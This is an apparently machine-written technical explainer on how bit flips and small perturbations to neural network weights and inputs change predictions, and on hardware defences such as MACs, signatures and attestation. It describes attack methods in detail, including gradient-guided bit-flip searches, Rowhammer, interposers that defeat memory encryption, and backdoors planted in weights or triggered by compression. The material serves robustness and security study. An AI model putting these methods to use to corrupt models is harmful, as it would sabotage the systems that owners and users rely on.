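# Integrity of neural network weights and inputs: how small changes alter predictions, and how hardware can prove authenticity

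## Where weights and inputs live, and what it means for them to be intact

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned from examples, called weights or parameters. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. To make a prediction, a computer combines an input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, with the weights W through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for each possible answer. Researchers write this as a function f(x, W), and the prediction is the answer with the highest score. The possible answers are labels such as "stop sign" for an image classifier, and tokens (words and fragments of words that could come next) for a language model.

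If the code is unchanged and the arithmetic works, x and W fully determine those scores. Anyone who relies on a prediction therefore relies on both sets of numbers having reached the processor unaltered. Computers store them as bits in ordinary memory, where bits sometimes change.

Weights are easier to check than inputs, because W stays the same from one prediction to the next and a correct copy usually exists somewhere, whereas each input is new. But a damaged weight stays damaged until someone reloads the model. Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured the effect in *Not All Errors Are Equal* by flipping single bits in three language models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a programming test, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. A flip in a temporary value while the model processed the prompt lowered the average to 40.2%. A flip in a stored weight at the same stage lowered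 it to 38.2%, because the bad weight kept affecting every token that followed.

### From a published file to the processor

Weights reach most users as a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Whoever controls the developer's account, the hosting site or the network connection could replace the file before it arrives. Once it is on the user's disk, any program with write permission can alter it, and a failing drive can corrupt it.

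To run the model, a loading program copies the file into host memory, the machine's main DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, which holds each bit as a small electric charge). The operating system controls this memory. On a rented server, the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, controls it too. The weights then go to an accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications that neural networks need, such as a graphics processor (GPU). A data-centre GPU has its own DRAM. In many phones and robots, the main processor, the accelerator, the camera's image processor and the engines that copy data all share a single physical DRAM, as *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes.

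Weights move last into on-chip memory (SRAM), which sits beside the multipliers and is fast but small. Naskar puts ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, at 46.8 megabytes and the on-chip memory of one common edge accelerator at 4 megabytes, so the chip has to fetch weights piece by piece from DRAM, which is outside the processor chip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation, lasers and supply-voltage disturbances among the things that can corrupt weights in DRAM or SRAM. A given weight stays in SRAM only briefly, but its copy in DRAM remains there for as long as the model is in service.

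### From a sensor or a keyboard to the processor

An image processor turns a camera sensor's readings into a frame and writes it to a buffer in DRAM. Software then crops and rescales the frame, and a copying engine moves the result to the accelerator. Someone could rearrange the scene in front of the lens, replace the camera or tap its cable, tamper with the driver software, or alter the buffer. On a device with shared memory, the buffer is in the same DRAM as the weights, so whatever can alter one can often alter the other.

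With text, the main processor instead splits the prompt into tokens and passes them to the GPU. There, as Huang and colleagues explain, the model converts them into a key-value cache (KV cache). This is a working record of the conversation that the model reads for every token it produces. The prompt therefore stays in GPU memory, in converted form, throughout the reply, and a fault in the cache can change the answer even if the user's words arrived intact.

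### What one bit is worth

A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. How much it matters depends on the number format and on which bit flips.

In signed 8-bit integers (INT8), the simplest case, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. In general, flipping bit j (counting from zero at the low end) changes the integer by 2^j, so flipping the top bit changes it by half the format's range (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, *SANAI*, 2026). A scale factor converts these integers into the real weights, with the largest weight in a group set to 127. Flipping the top bit therefore changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight in its group, and no other single flip changes it more.

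Floating-point formats have a far higher one. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has a sign bit, five exponent bits that set the scale, and ten mantissa bits that fill in the detail. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024),

where E and M are the exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, work through the example of 0.5, for which E is 14 (binary 01110) and M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to E, which multiplies the number by 65,536. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit adds about a tenth of one percent.

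BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers a much wider range of magnitudes, so the same kind of bit flip changes a value by more.

| Format | Stored value | Bit flipped | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 5 | lowest | 4 |
| INT8 | 5 | top (sign) | −123 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
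| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

If the stored value is 1.0, flipping the top exponent bit gives infinity in either 16-bit format. *TFL* (2026) points out that such values can cause errors while the program runs. Someone will probably notice a model that crashes, which makes this flip less useful to an attacker. The flip from 0.5 to −0.5 is harder to notice because it leaves a plausible weight.

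Experiments match the arithmetic, at least for flips in random places. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in a model's temporary FP16 values, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell to 62.8% if they flipped the top exponent bit and stayed above 80% for every other position. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports 2,400 trials on the cache of Qwen3-8B, a language model in BF16. Damage generally rose from the lowest mantissa bit to the top exponent bit, with the sign bit in between. At every position except the top exponent bit, the altered text still scored as close in meaning to the original, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that when faults were injected during the training of a small language model, only those in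 exponent bits had a measurable effect.

Huang and colleagues also rank the formats by how well a model recovers, with integers first, then FP16, 32-bit floating point, and BF16 last. They attribute BF16's poor recovery to its wide exponent, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits. The 32-bit format has twice as many bits in total, so a random flip lands in its exponent a quarter of the time instead of half, which may account for the rest.

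### Intact, genuine, current and secret

People often say "secure" when they mean one of four separate properties. Data has integrity if nobody and nothing has changed it since a trusted party wrote it. It has authenticity if it comes from its stated source, freshness if it is the latest version, and confidentiality if outsiders cannot read it. Data can have some of these properties without the others. In what security researchers call a replay, an attacker replaces a developer's corrected weights with last year's file. That file is unaltered and comes from the developer, but it is out of date.

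Four tools recur in the defences.

- A cryptographic hash condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. It is only as good as the place the reference value came from: an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash printed next to it has won.
- A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for altered data, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one.
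- A digital signature removes that drawback by using two keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.
- A nonce is a random value used once. A verifier sends a new one and demands to see it inside the signed reply, so a recording of an earlier reply fails.

A valid MAC or signature on its own does nothing for freshness, since an old file with its old tag still passes.

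The list omits encryption because it provides confidentiality but not necessarily integrity, though many people assume it provides both. For example, Naskar's design for protecting weights on edge devices encrypts each weight by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which inverts the weight's bits wherever the stream has a 1. Decryption applies the same stream again, so inverting one bit of the encrypted data inverts the same bit of the decrypted weight. If the INT8 weight is again 5, an attacker without the key cannot tell its value, but can invert the top bit of the encrypted byte and make the accelerator receive −123 without being detected. Naskar calls this gap security-critical and proposes adding MACs in future work.

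Server processors generally encrypt memory with a different mode, AES-XTS, under which a tampered block decrypts to unpredictable garbage. An attacker can't choose what the altered data becomes, but the encryption doesn't detect the change, and an old block put back at its old address decrypts correctly. Intel states in a notice about attacks on its chips that this encryption provides no integrity or anti-replay protection against an attacker with physical access. Two generations of AMD's encrypted virtual machines had the same weakness to attacks from software. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a malicious hypervisor could corrupt a customer's encrypted pages, replay them or swap them undetected, even though it couldn't read them. AMD added hardware checks against this in the next generation.

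### Four sources of change

How good a defence is depends on what it has to stop. Most of the cases that matter come from four sources, each more powerful than the one before.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues name low supply voltage, ageing and radiation as causes of accidental bit flips. Nobody chooses where these flips land, so they tend to do less harm than targeted ones. Still, one bit in sixteen in a 16-bit floating-point model is a top exponent bit, so harmful flips aren't rare. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults, but Huang and colleagues note that not every GPU or on-chip memory has full coverage.

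The next step up is another program on the same machine, such as an app on a phone or a different customer's virtual machine on a cloud server. The operating system or hypervisor blocks it from directly accessing the model's memory, so it has to corrupt that memory indirectly. One way is Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker has a target in mind but can flip only the bits that the chip's physical defects allow.

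The machine's operator has no such limits. Operator here means the cloud company, an employee with administrator rights, or any intruder who has taken over the operating system or hypervisor. Asad and colleagues list what a hostile hypervisor can do: read and write any region of host memory, choose which physical pages a customer's addresses map to, pause and restore the customer's machine, and control the devices that supply its inputs. None of this takes much skill. Naskar, with ordinary administrator rights and no software exploit, recovered every byte of three networks' weights from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson board, though the experiment tested only reading. Processors with trusted execution environments aim to keep the operator out, and they provide evidence through attestation, a signed statement of what is running.

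The most powerful attacker has physical access to the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. *SecDDR* (2022), a design for protecting those wires, assumes an attacker who can target any component outside the processor chip. The usual tool is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their interposer only observes traffic. Another team's interposer, Battering RAM, gave its builders arbitrary read and write access to memory that Intel's technology was supposed to protect, according to Intel's notice. Wilke's dissertation at the University of Lübeck describes how brief physical access to the memory modules can set up duplicate addresses, through which an attacker using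 only software can later write to protected memory on AMD machines.

Chip makers mostly don't promise to stop this last attacker. Asad and colleagues defend that choice but acknowledge an awkward consequence. In the cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor typically also houses the hardware, so the customer has to trust it with the hardware while distrusting it with the hypervisor.

### Harmful inputs through the front door

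All four sources make the bits that reach the multipliers differ from the bits that someone legitimately put there. Many attacks involve no such change. For example, someone can put carefully designed stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit. The camera records the sign faithfully, every later copy of the image is exact, and a signature made inside the camera would be valid. The image is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong, but the alteration was made to the sign itself, before there was any data to protect. Asad and colleagues make the same distinction for software in general. Their hardware protects the environment in which a program runs, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in the program by sending malicious input through legitimate channels.

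Published weights can contain a backdoor, added by the developer or by someone who interfered with the training, that makes a particular pattern in the input produce an answer the attacker chose. Every downloaded copy still matches the published hash, because the file hasn't changed since publication.

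## Why inputs and weights are sensitive in the same way

Neural networks compute in layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W and passes the results on, usually through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of Wx is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so weights and inputs affect the result only through their products with each other.

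Suppose someone changes the input by d and the weights by D. Before the ReLU, the layer's result changes by

(W + D)(x + d) − Wx = Wd + Dx + Dd.

Wd is the change in the input multiplied by the old weights, so it is large when the change falls on inputs with large weights. Dx is the change in the weights multiplied by the old input, so altering a weight adds nothing to Dx if its old input is zero. Dd is the product of the two changes, so it is zero unless both the weights and the input change, and it is usually small enough to ignore when both changes are small. For example, if a single weight of 2 and a single input of 3 both increase by 0.1, their product rises from 6 to 6.51. Wd contributes 0.2 of that increase, Dx 0.3 and Dd 0.01.

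### A score with 1,000 inputs

Real layers add up hundreds or thousands of such products. For example, a score might be a plain weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, where each input is either 0.5 or -0.5 and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01.

Moving each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, raises the score. Each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they add 0.1. Moving each weight by 0.0002 instead, up where its input is positive and down where its input is negative, adds 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 per move and the same 0.1 in total. Both are 2% changes, since the inputs have size 0.5 and the weights have size 0.01. Making both changes at once raises the score by 0.2, give or take at most 0.002 from the products of the input and weight changes (Dd).

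How much a shift of 0.1 matters depends on how much the products in the original sum cancel. If all 1,000 products are positive, the score is 5, and the shift is only 2% of it. If the products have random signs, they mostly cancel, and a typical score is about 0.16 (0.005 × √1000). A 2% change in the inputs or weights then moves the score by more than half its usual size, which can easily reverse a decision.

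The direction of the change matters just as much. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects also mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.003, roughly thirty times less than in the worst case. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This fits a remark in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

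Random changes to weights and inputs also have similar effects. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) describes a test on a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons and random weights. The noise was far larger than 2%, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the number it was added to. Over 100 runs with 100 random inputs each, noise on the weights and noise on the inputs produced similar distributions of outputs. The network was untrained, so the test confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about a working classifier.

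### The worst direction in a deep network

In a deep network each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, and the functions in between bend the result, so no short exact formula covers the whole. For small changes, a linear approximation does the job. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker tries to raise it. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the network increases on its own. If g is the gradient for the inputs and G the gradient for the weights, then

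loss(x + d, W + D) ≈ loss(x, W) + Σ g_i d_i + Σ G_j D_j.

The two sums correspond to Wd and Dx. The counterpart of Dd is of second order and drops out.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write out the input part layer by layer. A small change d moves the output by approximately

S_L W_L ⋯ S_2 W_2 S_1 W_1 d,

where W_k holds the weights of layer k and S_k the slopes of its activation functions, the ReLUs or similar functions that follow the multiplication. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Near any given input, then, a ReLU network behaves like one large linear layer built from the units that happen to be on.

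The gradient for a weight is the value entering that weight times the rate at which the loss changes with the sum that the weight feeds into. Backpropagation, the backward calculation used in training, finds those rates for every unit in a single pass. Both g and G follow from these rates, so anyone who can compute one can get the other with little extra computation.

Now suppose each input may move by at most ε. The term g_i d_i can't exceed ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when d_i is +ε for a positive g_i and −ε for a negative one. No term affects another, so the sum is largest when every term is:

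d_i = ε × sign(g_i), which raises the loss by about ε × Σ|g_i|.

The same argument applies to weights. If each weight may change by at most ε, the worst change is D_j = ε × sign(G_j). In the example with 1,000 inputs, the gradient of the score is w with respect to the inputs and x with respect to the weights, so the worst input change followed the signs of the weights and the worst weight change followed the signs of the inputs.

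Balda and colleagues also prove this for other limits on the size of the change. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the worst change is proportional to the gradient itself. With the training loss and a limit per coordinate, their formula gives the fast gradient sign method, an early way of making adversarial examples. By similar reasoning, if the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, the attacker should put the whole change into the one number with the largest gradient. Memory faults come closest to this last case, since they change a few weights by a lot. Attackers who flip bits also use gradients to choose which bits to flip.

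The formula also gives the change needed to close a margin m, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. Every coordinate has to move by at least m divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the margin in the example is 0.1, the minimum move is 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the inputs and 0.1/500 = 0.0002 for the weights, as before.

For a deep network these figures are only estimates, because the gradient changes as the input or the weights move. Balda and colleagues mention that other researchers have challenged the "linearity hypothesis", which holds that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear. Practical searches account for the changing gradient by taking small signed steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and cutting back any coordinate that has moved too far. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight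 Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) took this method from input attacks and ran it on weights for 200 steps, which sharply reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on handwritten digits.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

For a single input the link between the two kinds of change is exact. Take any nonzero x and any change d, and set

D = W d xᵀ / |x|²,

where xᵀ is x written as a row and |x|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying xᵀ by x gives |x|², so

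Dx = W d (xᵀx) / |x|² = Wd, and therefore (W + D)x = W(x + d).

Applying the altered weights to the original input gives exactly the same result as applying the original weights to the altered input. The matrix D has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single row, xᵀ.

In the example, |x|² is 250 and Wd is 0.1, so D is 0.0004 times xᵀ. That moves each weight by 0.0002 in the direction of its input's sign, which is the worst weight change found earlier.

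*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proves the identity and derives the size of D. Its formula implies that D is no larger relative to W than d is relative to x, if the size of W is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A weight change of at most 2% can therefore reproduce the effect of a 2% input change. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) proves a theorem on the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output, which implies that no weight change smaller than D has the same effect on x.

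If D goes into the first layer, the identity holds for the whole network, because every later layer receives the same numbers as before. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) uses a first-order approximation to reach this conclusion for small changes. If the first layer is fully connected, the conclusion holds for changes of any size. Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, usually can't store D because they reuse a small set of weights at every position in the image.

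Liew and colleagues apply the identity to the last block of a language model, where they claim it only to first order, to detect confident false answers. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt and measure how the gradient of the last block's weights responds. For 100 answers from Llama-3-8B, the resulting score correlated at 0.855 with the sharpest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. This is weaker support for the link than the high correlation suggests, because the score already contains the size of the weight gradient, so some correlation would appear anyway.

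They also compared input noise with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and found that input noise detected false answers at least as well in five of six settings. They call this proof of the equivalence, but two methods can perform alike for other reasons. Their table also lists the same six figures, to four decimal places, for input noise and for adding "Please answer this:" to the prompt, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

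### What the new weights do to other inputs

The identity holds for one x, but the altered weights process every input. For another input u,

Du = Wd × (x·u) / |x|²,

where x·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the effect that adding d to u would have had, scaled by how much u resembles x. If u equals x, the effect is complete. If x·u is zero, the effect vanishes, and if x·u is negative, it reverses. Pixel brightnesses are never negative, so two raw images almost always have a positive x·u. A weight change built for one photograph will therefore push most other photographs in the same direction to some degree.

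The converse of the identity can fail because some weight changes have no matching input change. To imitate D at x, an input change d must satisfy Wd = Dx, and there may be no such d. For example, a layer with one input and two outputs, both with weight 1, gives equal outputs for every input. Raising one of the weights to 1.1 makes the outputs unequal, which no input change could do. Even when a suitable d exists for x, it generally won't work for u, and it may require pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

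The converse does hold if D equals WA for some table A. Then Dx = W(Ax), so the input change d = Ax has the same effect as the weight change D for every x. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) proves an approximate version for deep networks, in which a change that multiplies a layer's weights can be carried back one layer at a time until it becomes a transformation of the input. There is no reason to expect weight changes caused by memory faults to take this form.

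### How much change a margin can absorb

A prediction survives as long as the change in the scores is smaller than the margin. Tsai and colleagues put an upper limit on that change. Suppose every weight in one hidden layer may move by at most ε. The gap between any two class scores then changes by at most the product of

- ε,
- the total activation entering the layer (the sum of its inputs' absolute values),
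- the row sum R of each later hidden layer, and
- the total difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer.

R is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights feeding any one unit in a layer. The first two factors limit how much any unit's value can change in the altered layer. Each later layer can multiply an error by at most its own R, and the final factor converts the resulting error into a difference between two scores. If the product is smaller than the margin over every other class, no permitted change to that layer can alter the prediction. When the altered layer is the last one, the limit is 2ε times the total activation entering it. The factor of 2 is needed because an attacker can lower the winning class's weights and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

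A companion paper covers changes to both inputs and weights. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, let every input move by at most ε_x and every weight in hidden layer N by at most ε_w. The error leaving that layer is then at most

ε_w × (total activation entering layer N) + ε_x × R_1 ⋯ R_{N−1} × (R_N + n ε_w),

where n is the number of inputs to layer N. Later layers multiply it exactly as before. The single-layer expansion is easy to recognise here: the part with ε_w alone is Dx, the part with ε_x and R_N is Wd, and the part with both ε_x and ε_w is Dd.

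Both papers extend their bounds to changes in every layer at once. As printed, the extended bound can fail when some weights are negative. In one example, an input of 1 feeds two units, each through a weight of 1. A third unit combines their outputs with weights 1 and −1, and its own output feeds two class scores, each through a weight of 1. The third unit outputs 0, so the scores are tied. If every weight can change by up to 0.1, the third unit can reach 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40, and final weights of 1.1 and 0.9 then produce a gap of 0.08 between the scores. The printed formula limits the gap to 0.044. The formula is wrong here because it estimates the largest possible activations by raising every weight, which also raises activations that the next layer subtracts. Replacing these estimates with true upper limits on the activations corrects the bound, and in this example gives exactly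 0.08.

With or without the repair, such bounds become very loose over several layers because the row sums multiply. If each layer has 1,000 units, with weights of size 0.01 and random signs, each row sum is 10, so over five layers the bound multiplies an error by 100,000. An error with no particular pattern would shrink to about a third of its size at each layer (0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32), even before the ReLUs reduced it further. An error does the most damage to a unit when it matches the signs of that unit's weights. It can't match the signs for all 1,000 units at once, but multiplying the row sums assumes that it can. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that only small weight changes keep the worst-case error below the margin. The true worst case lies between the damage that a gradient search finds and the damage that the bound allows.

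### Tighter guarantees and what they cost

Finding the exact worst case is computationally hard for ReLU networks, and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding random noise to the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. The paper does give a tight bound for one specially constructed network. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the network's output changes by at most a weighted sum of the changes to its parameters, with no coefficient greater than 2. Networks produced by ordinary training don't have this structure.

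Evans and Tanner improve on the product of row sums in two ways. For a change confined to one layer, they give an exact formula for the smallest change that produces a chosen set of scores. It requires that the later layers can be run backwards near the point in question. ReLUs break that condition, and then the formula gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. Their other result applies to any architecture and to changes in several layers. Let L be the greatest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. Then any weight change that alters the prediction has a Euclidean size of at least

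margin / (√2 × L).

The same formula holds for input changes, with L measured for the input instead. Evans and Tanner report that the exact and general results were of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that the general bound is not much looser than the exact one. But they had to estimate L for trained networks, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee is false.

Their results also cover weight changes that the owner makes on purpose, such as compressing a model to save memory. An attacker can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the user compresses the model. If compression discards part of the final layer, the runner-up overtakes the winner exactly when the discarded part contributed more than the whole margin between them. Evans and Tanner use this to calculate how much compression is safe, and show in experiments that compressing further can activate a backdoor.

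A network can also be built so that L is known from the start. *Lipschitz Thinking* does this by limiting how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. A single forward pass then gives both the prediction and a distance within which no change to the input can alter it. Training has to produce large margins within those limits while keeping the network accurate. The same limits should also help against weight changes, since later layers can't amplify an error that starts in an earlier one.

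*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) offers some support. Networks whose layers stretched vectors less tolerated more weight noise, and their predictions were guaranteed to stay the same under larger input changes. But protecting a network against changes to its inputs doesn't automatically protect it against changes to its weights. When Tsai and colleagues trained a network on adversarial images of digits, it was less robust to weight changes than an ordinarily trained one, though training against both kinds of change helped.

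All these bounds treat weight changes as small and spread out, which suits rounding errors better than bit flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the flips directly. Its program replaces a weight with the range of values it could take after a flip, then tracks the range of scores through the network for a whole region of inputs. If the predicted class keeps the highest score for every input in the region, the network is safe against that flip. If not, the program turns the question into an exact optimisation problem, which a standard solver can answer given enough time. The result is in effect a joint guarantee over a region of inputs and a set of flips.

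Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4 to 8 bits per weight on handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance. They allowed one to four flipped bits and proved most of the networks in their benchmark safe. The range-tracking step ran up to 30 times faster than checking every possible flipped network separately. Even the largest of these networks is much smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

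### Where the symmetry ends

The equations treat d and D alike, but an attacker faces different limits on each. An input change has to escape notice. Balda and colleagues would ideally require that a person still recognises the image correctly, but no formula for human sight exists, so like most researchers they limit the size of the change. Text is more restrictive because the attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust a word by a small amount.

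People don't look at weights, so visibility doesn't limit D. The attacker is limited instead by how many bits they can flip. Zhang and colleagues report that the most common Rowhammer tools typically flip one, and they assume by default that an attacker can alter a single parameter. That rules out the evenly spread change from the example, which would need at least one flip in each of the 1,000 weights. But a single flip can change a weight by far more than 2%.

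| Change to the example with 1,000 inputs | Numbers altered | Size of each change | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input, worst direction | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Every weight, worst direction | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Top bit of one INT8 weight | 1 | about 0.01 | about 0.005 |
| Top exponent bit of one FP16 weight | 1 | about 655 | about 328 |

In INT8, an attacker needs about 20 well-chosen flips to match a 2% change spread over all the weights. In FP16, a single flip causes a change more than 3,000 times as large as that 2% change. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which one INT-style flip is enough to change the network's answer. Flipping the sign bit of a 4-bit weight turns it from −0.14 into 1, the largest magnitude in its layer.

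Changing weights has a drawback for the attacker that changing an input doesn't. An altered input affects one query, whereas altered weights affect every later one, and if too many answers go wrong, the owner will notice. An attacker who wants to change the answer for x alone has to leave the answers for other inputs as they were. For a single layer, the cheapest way to do this exactly is to replace x in the rank-one formula with v, the part of x that no combination of the other inputs can reproduce:

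D = W d vᵀ / |v|².

This D has the full effect on x and none on the other inputs. Its size is |Wd|/|v|, so D has to be larger the more x resembles the inputs that must stay unaffected. If v is only 14% as long as x, D has to be about seven times as large as before. If x is a linear combination of those inputs, v is zero and no exact solution exists. A backdoor trigger makes the attacker's task easier because ordinary inputs never contain its pattern, so v is large.

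## Changing predictions by flipping bits in stored weights

Researchers long regarded neural networks as tolerant of damage to their weights. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, traces this view to Yann LeCun's 1990 paper "Optimal Brain Damage", which showed how to remove 60% of a network's parameters without harming its performance. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, cite an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They objected that such results describe the average effect of many changes, whereas an attacker looks for the few changes that do the most damage, so they measured the most damage a single flipped bit can do.

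### One flip in a 32-bit model

Hong and colleagues took 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights, flipped one bit at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. They call a weight vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits can remove more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. They tested every bit of every weight in eight small networks that read handwritten digits. Doing the same for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger models they used a tenth of the test images and flipped only exponent bits. For the largest networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit in a sample of 20,000 weights.

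In nearly every model, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every model also had at least one weight where flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy, which reduces a network that sorts digits into ten classes to guessing.

The sign of the weights probably explains why the share is so close to half. Most weights are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128. If the weight is positive, the unit it feeds produces an enormous number that dominates the later layers. If the weight is negative, the unit's sum becomes enormously negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network loses one unit, which usually does little harm. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that positive weights were more dangerous. When they gave one of the digit networks an activation function that lets negative values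 through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

An attacker hardly needs to choose which bit to flip in a model with 32-bit floating-point weights. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, and about half of those belong to positive weights, so roughly one random flip in 64 should do serious harm. Hong and colleagues report that an attacker with no knowledge of the model can reduce accuracy by up to 99% with a single flip.

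Low-precision weights remove most of this weakness. In the digit networks, they cut the vulnerable share from 50% to between 1% and 2%.

### Searching for the right bits in an 8-bit model

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) asked whether choosing bits carefully could make up for the smaller effect of each flip. They treated this as an optimisation problem, looking for the flips that raise the loss the most within a limit on how many bits may change. Trying every combination is infeasible. ResNet-18, one of the networks they attacked, stores its weights in 93.5 million bits, which gives more than 4 × 10^15 possible pairs.

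Their search starts from the gradient, as the search for adversarial examples does. If G is the gradient for a weight and s is its scale factor, then the gradient for bit j is

G × s × 2^j,

except that the top bit of an 8-bit integer has −128 in place of 2^j. Suppose that the stored integer is 5 (00000101), s is 0.001 and G is −2, so that the loss rises when the weight falls. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and should raise the loss by about 0.256. Clearing the bit worth 4 should raise it by only 0.008. Setting the bit worth 64 would increase the weight and so lower the loss, which is no use to the attacker.

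In each round, the search goes through the layers one at a time and finds the bit with the largest gradient in each. It flips that bit temporarily, runs some sample images through the network to measure the loss, and restores the bit. After testing every layer, it keeps the one flip that gave the highest loss. The next round starts from the damaged network, with new gradients. The search has to measure the loss because the gradient accurately estimates the effect of small changes only, and flipping a top bit is a large change.

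Rakin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran it five times on each network, with 256 randomly chosen images per run, and counted the bit flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

| Network (8-bit weights) | Bits of weights | Accuracy before | Median flips to fall below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
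| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

For ResNet-50, 11 flips change about five bits in every hundred million. The paper gives two different percentages for this, both wrong. Smaller networks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, usually needed fewer than 20 flips, although one run took 50. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference. Rakin and colleagues made all of these flips in software. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan later used hardware faults to flip a chain of targeted bits.

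The damaged networks' accuracy fell to the level of random guessing rather than to zero. Rakin and colleagues point out that adversarial examples can drive accuracy to zero because an attacker can design a separate change for each image, whereas one set of altered weights has to process every image.

### Why random flips do so little

As a control, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

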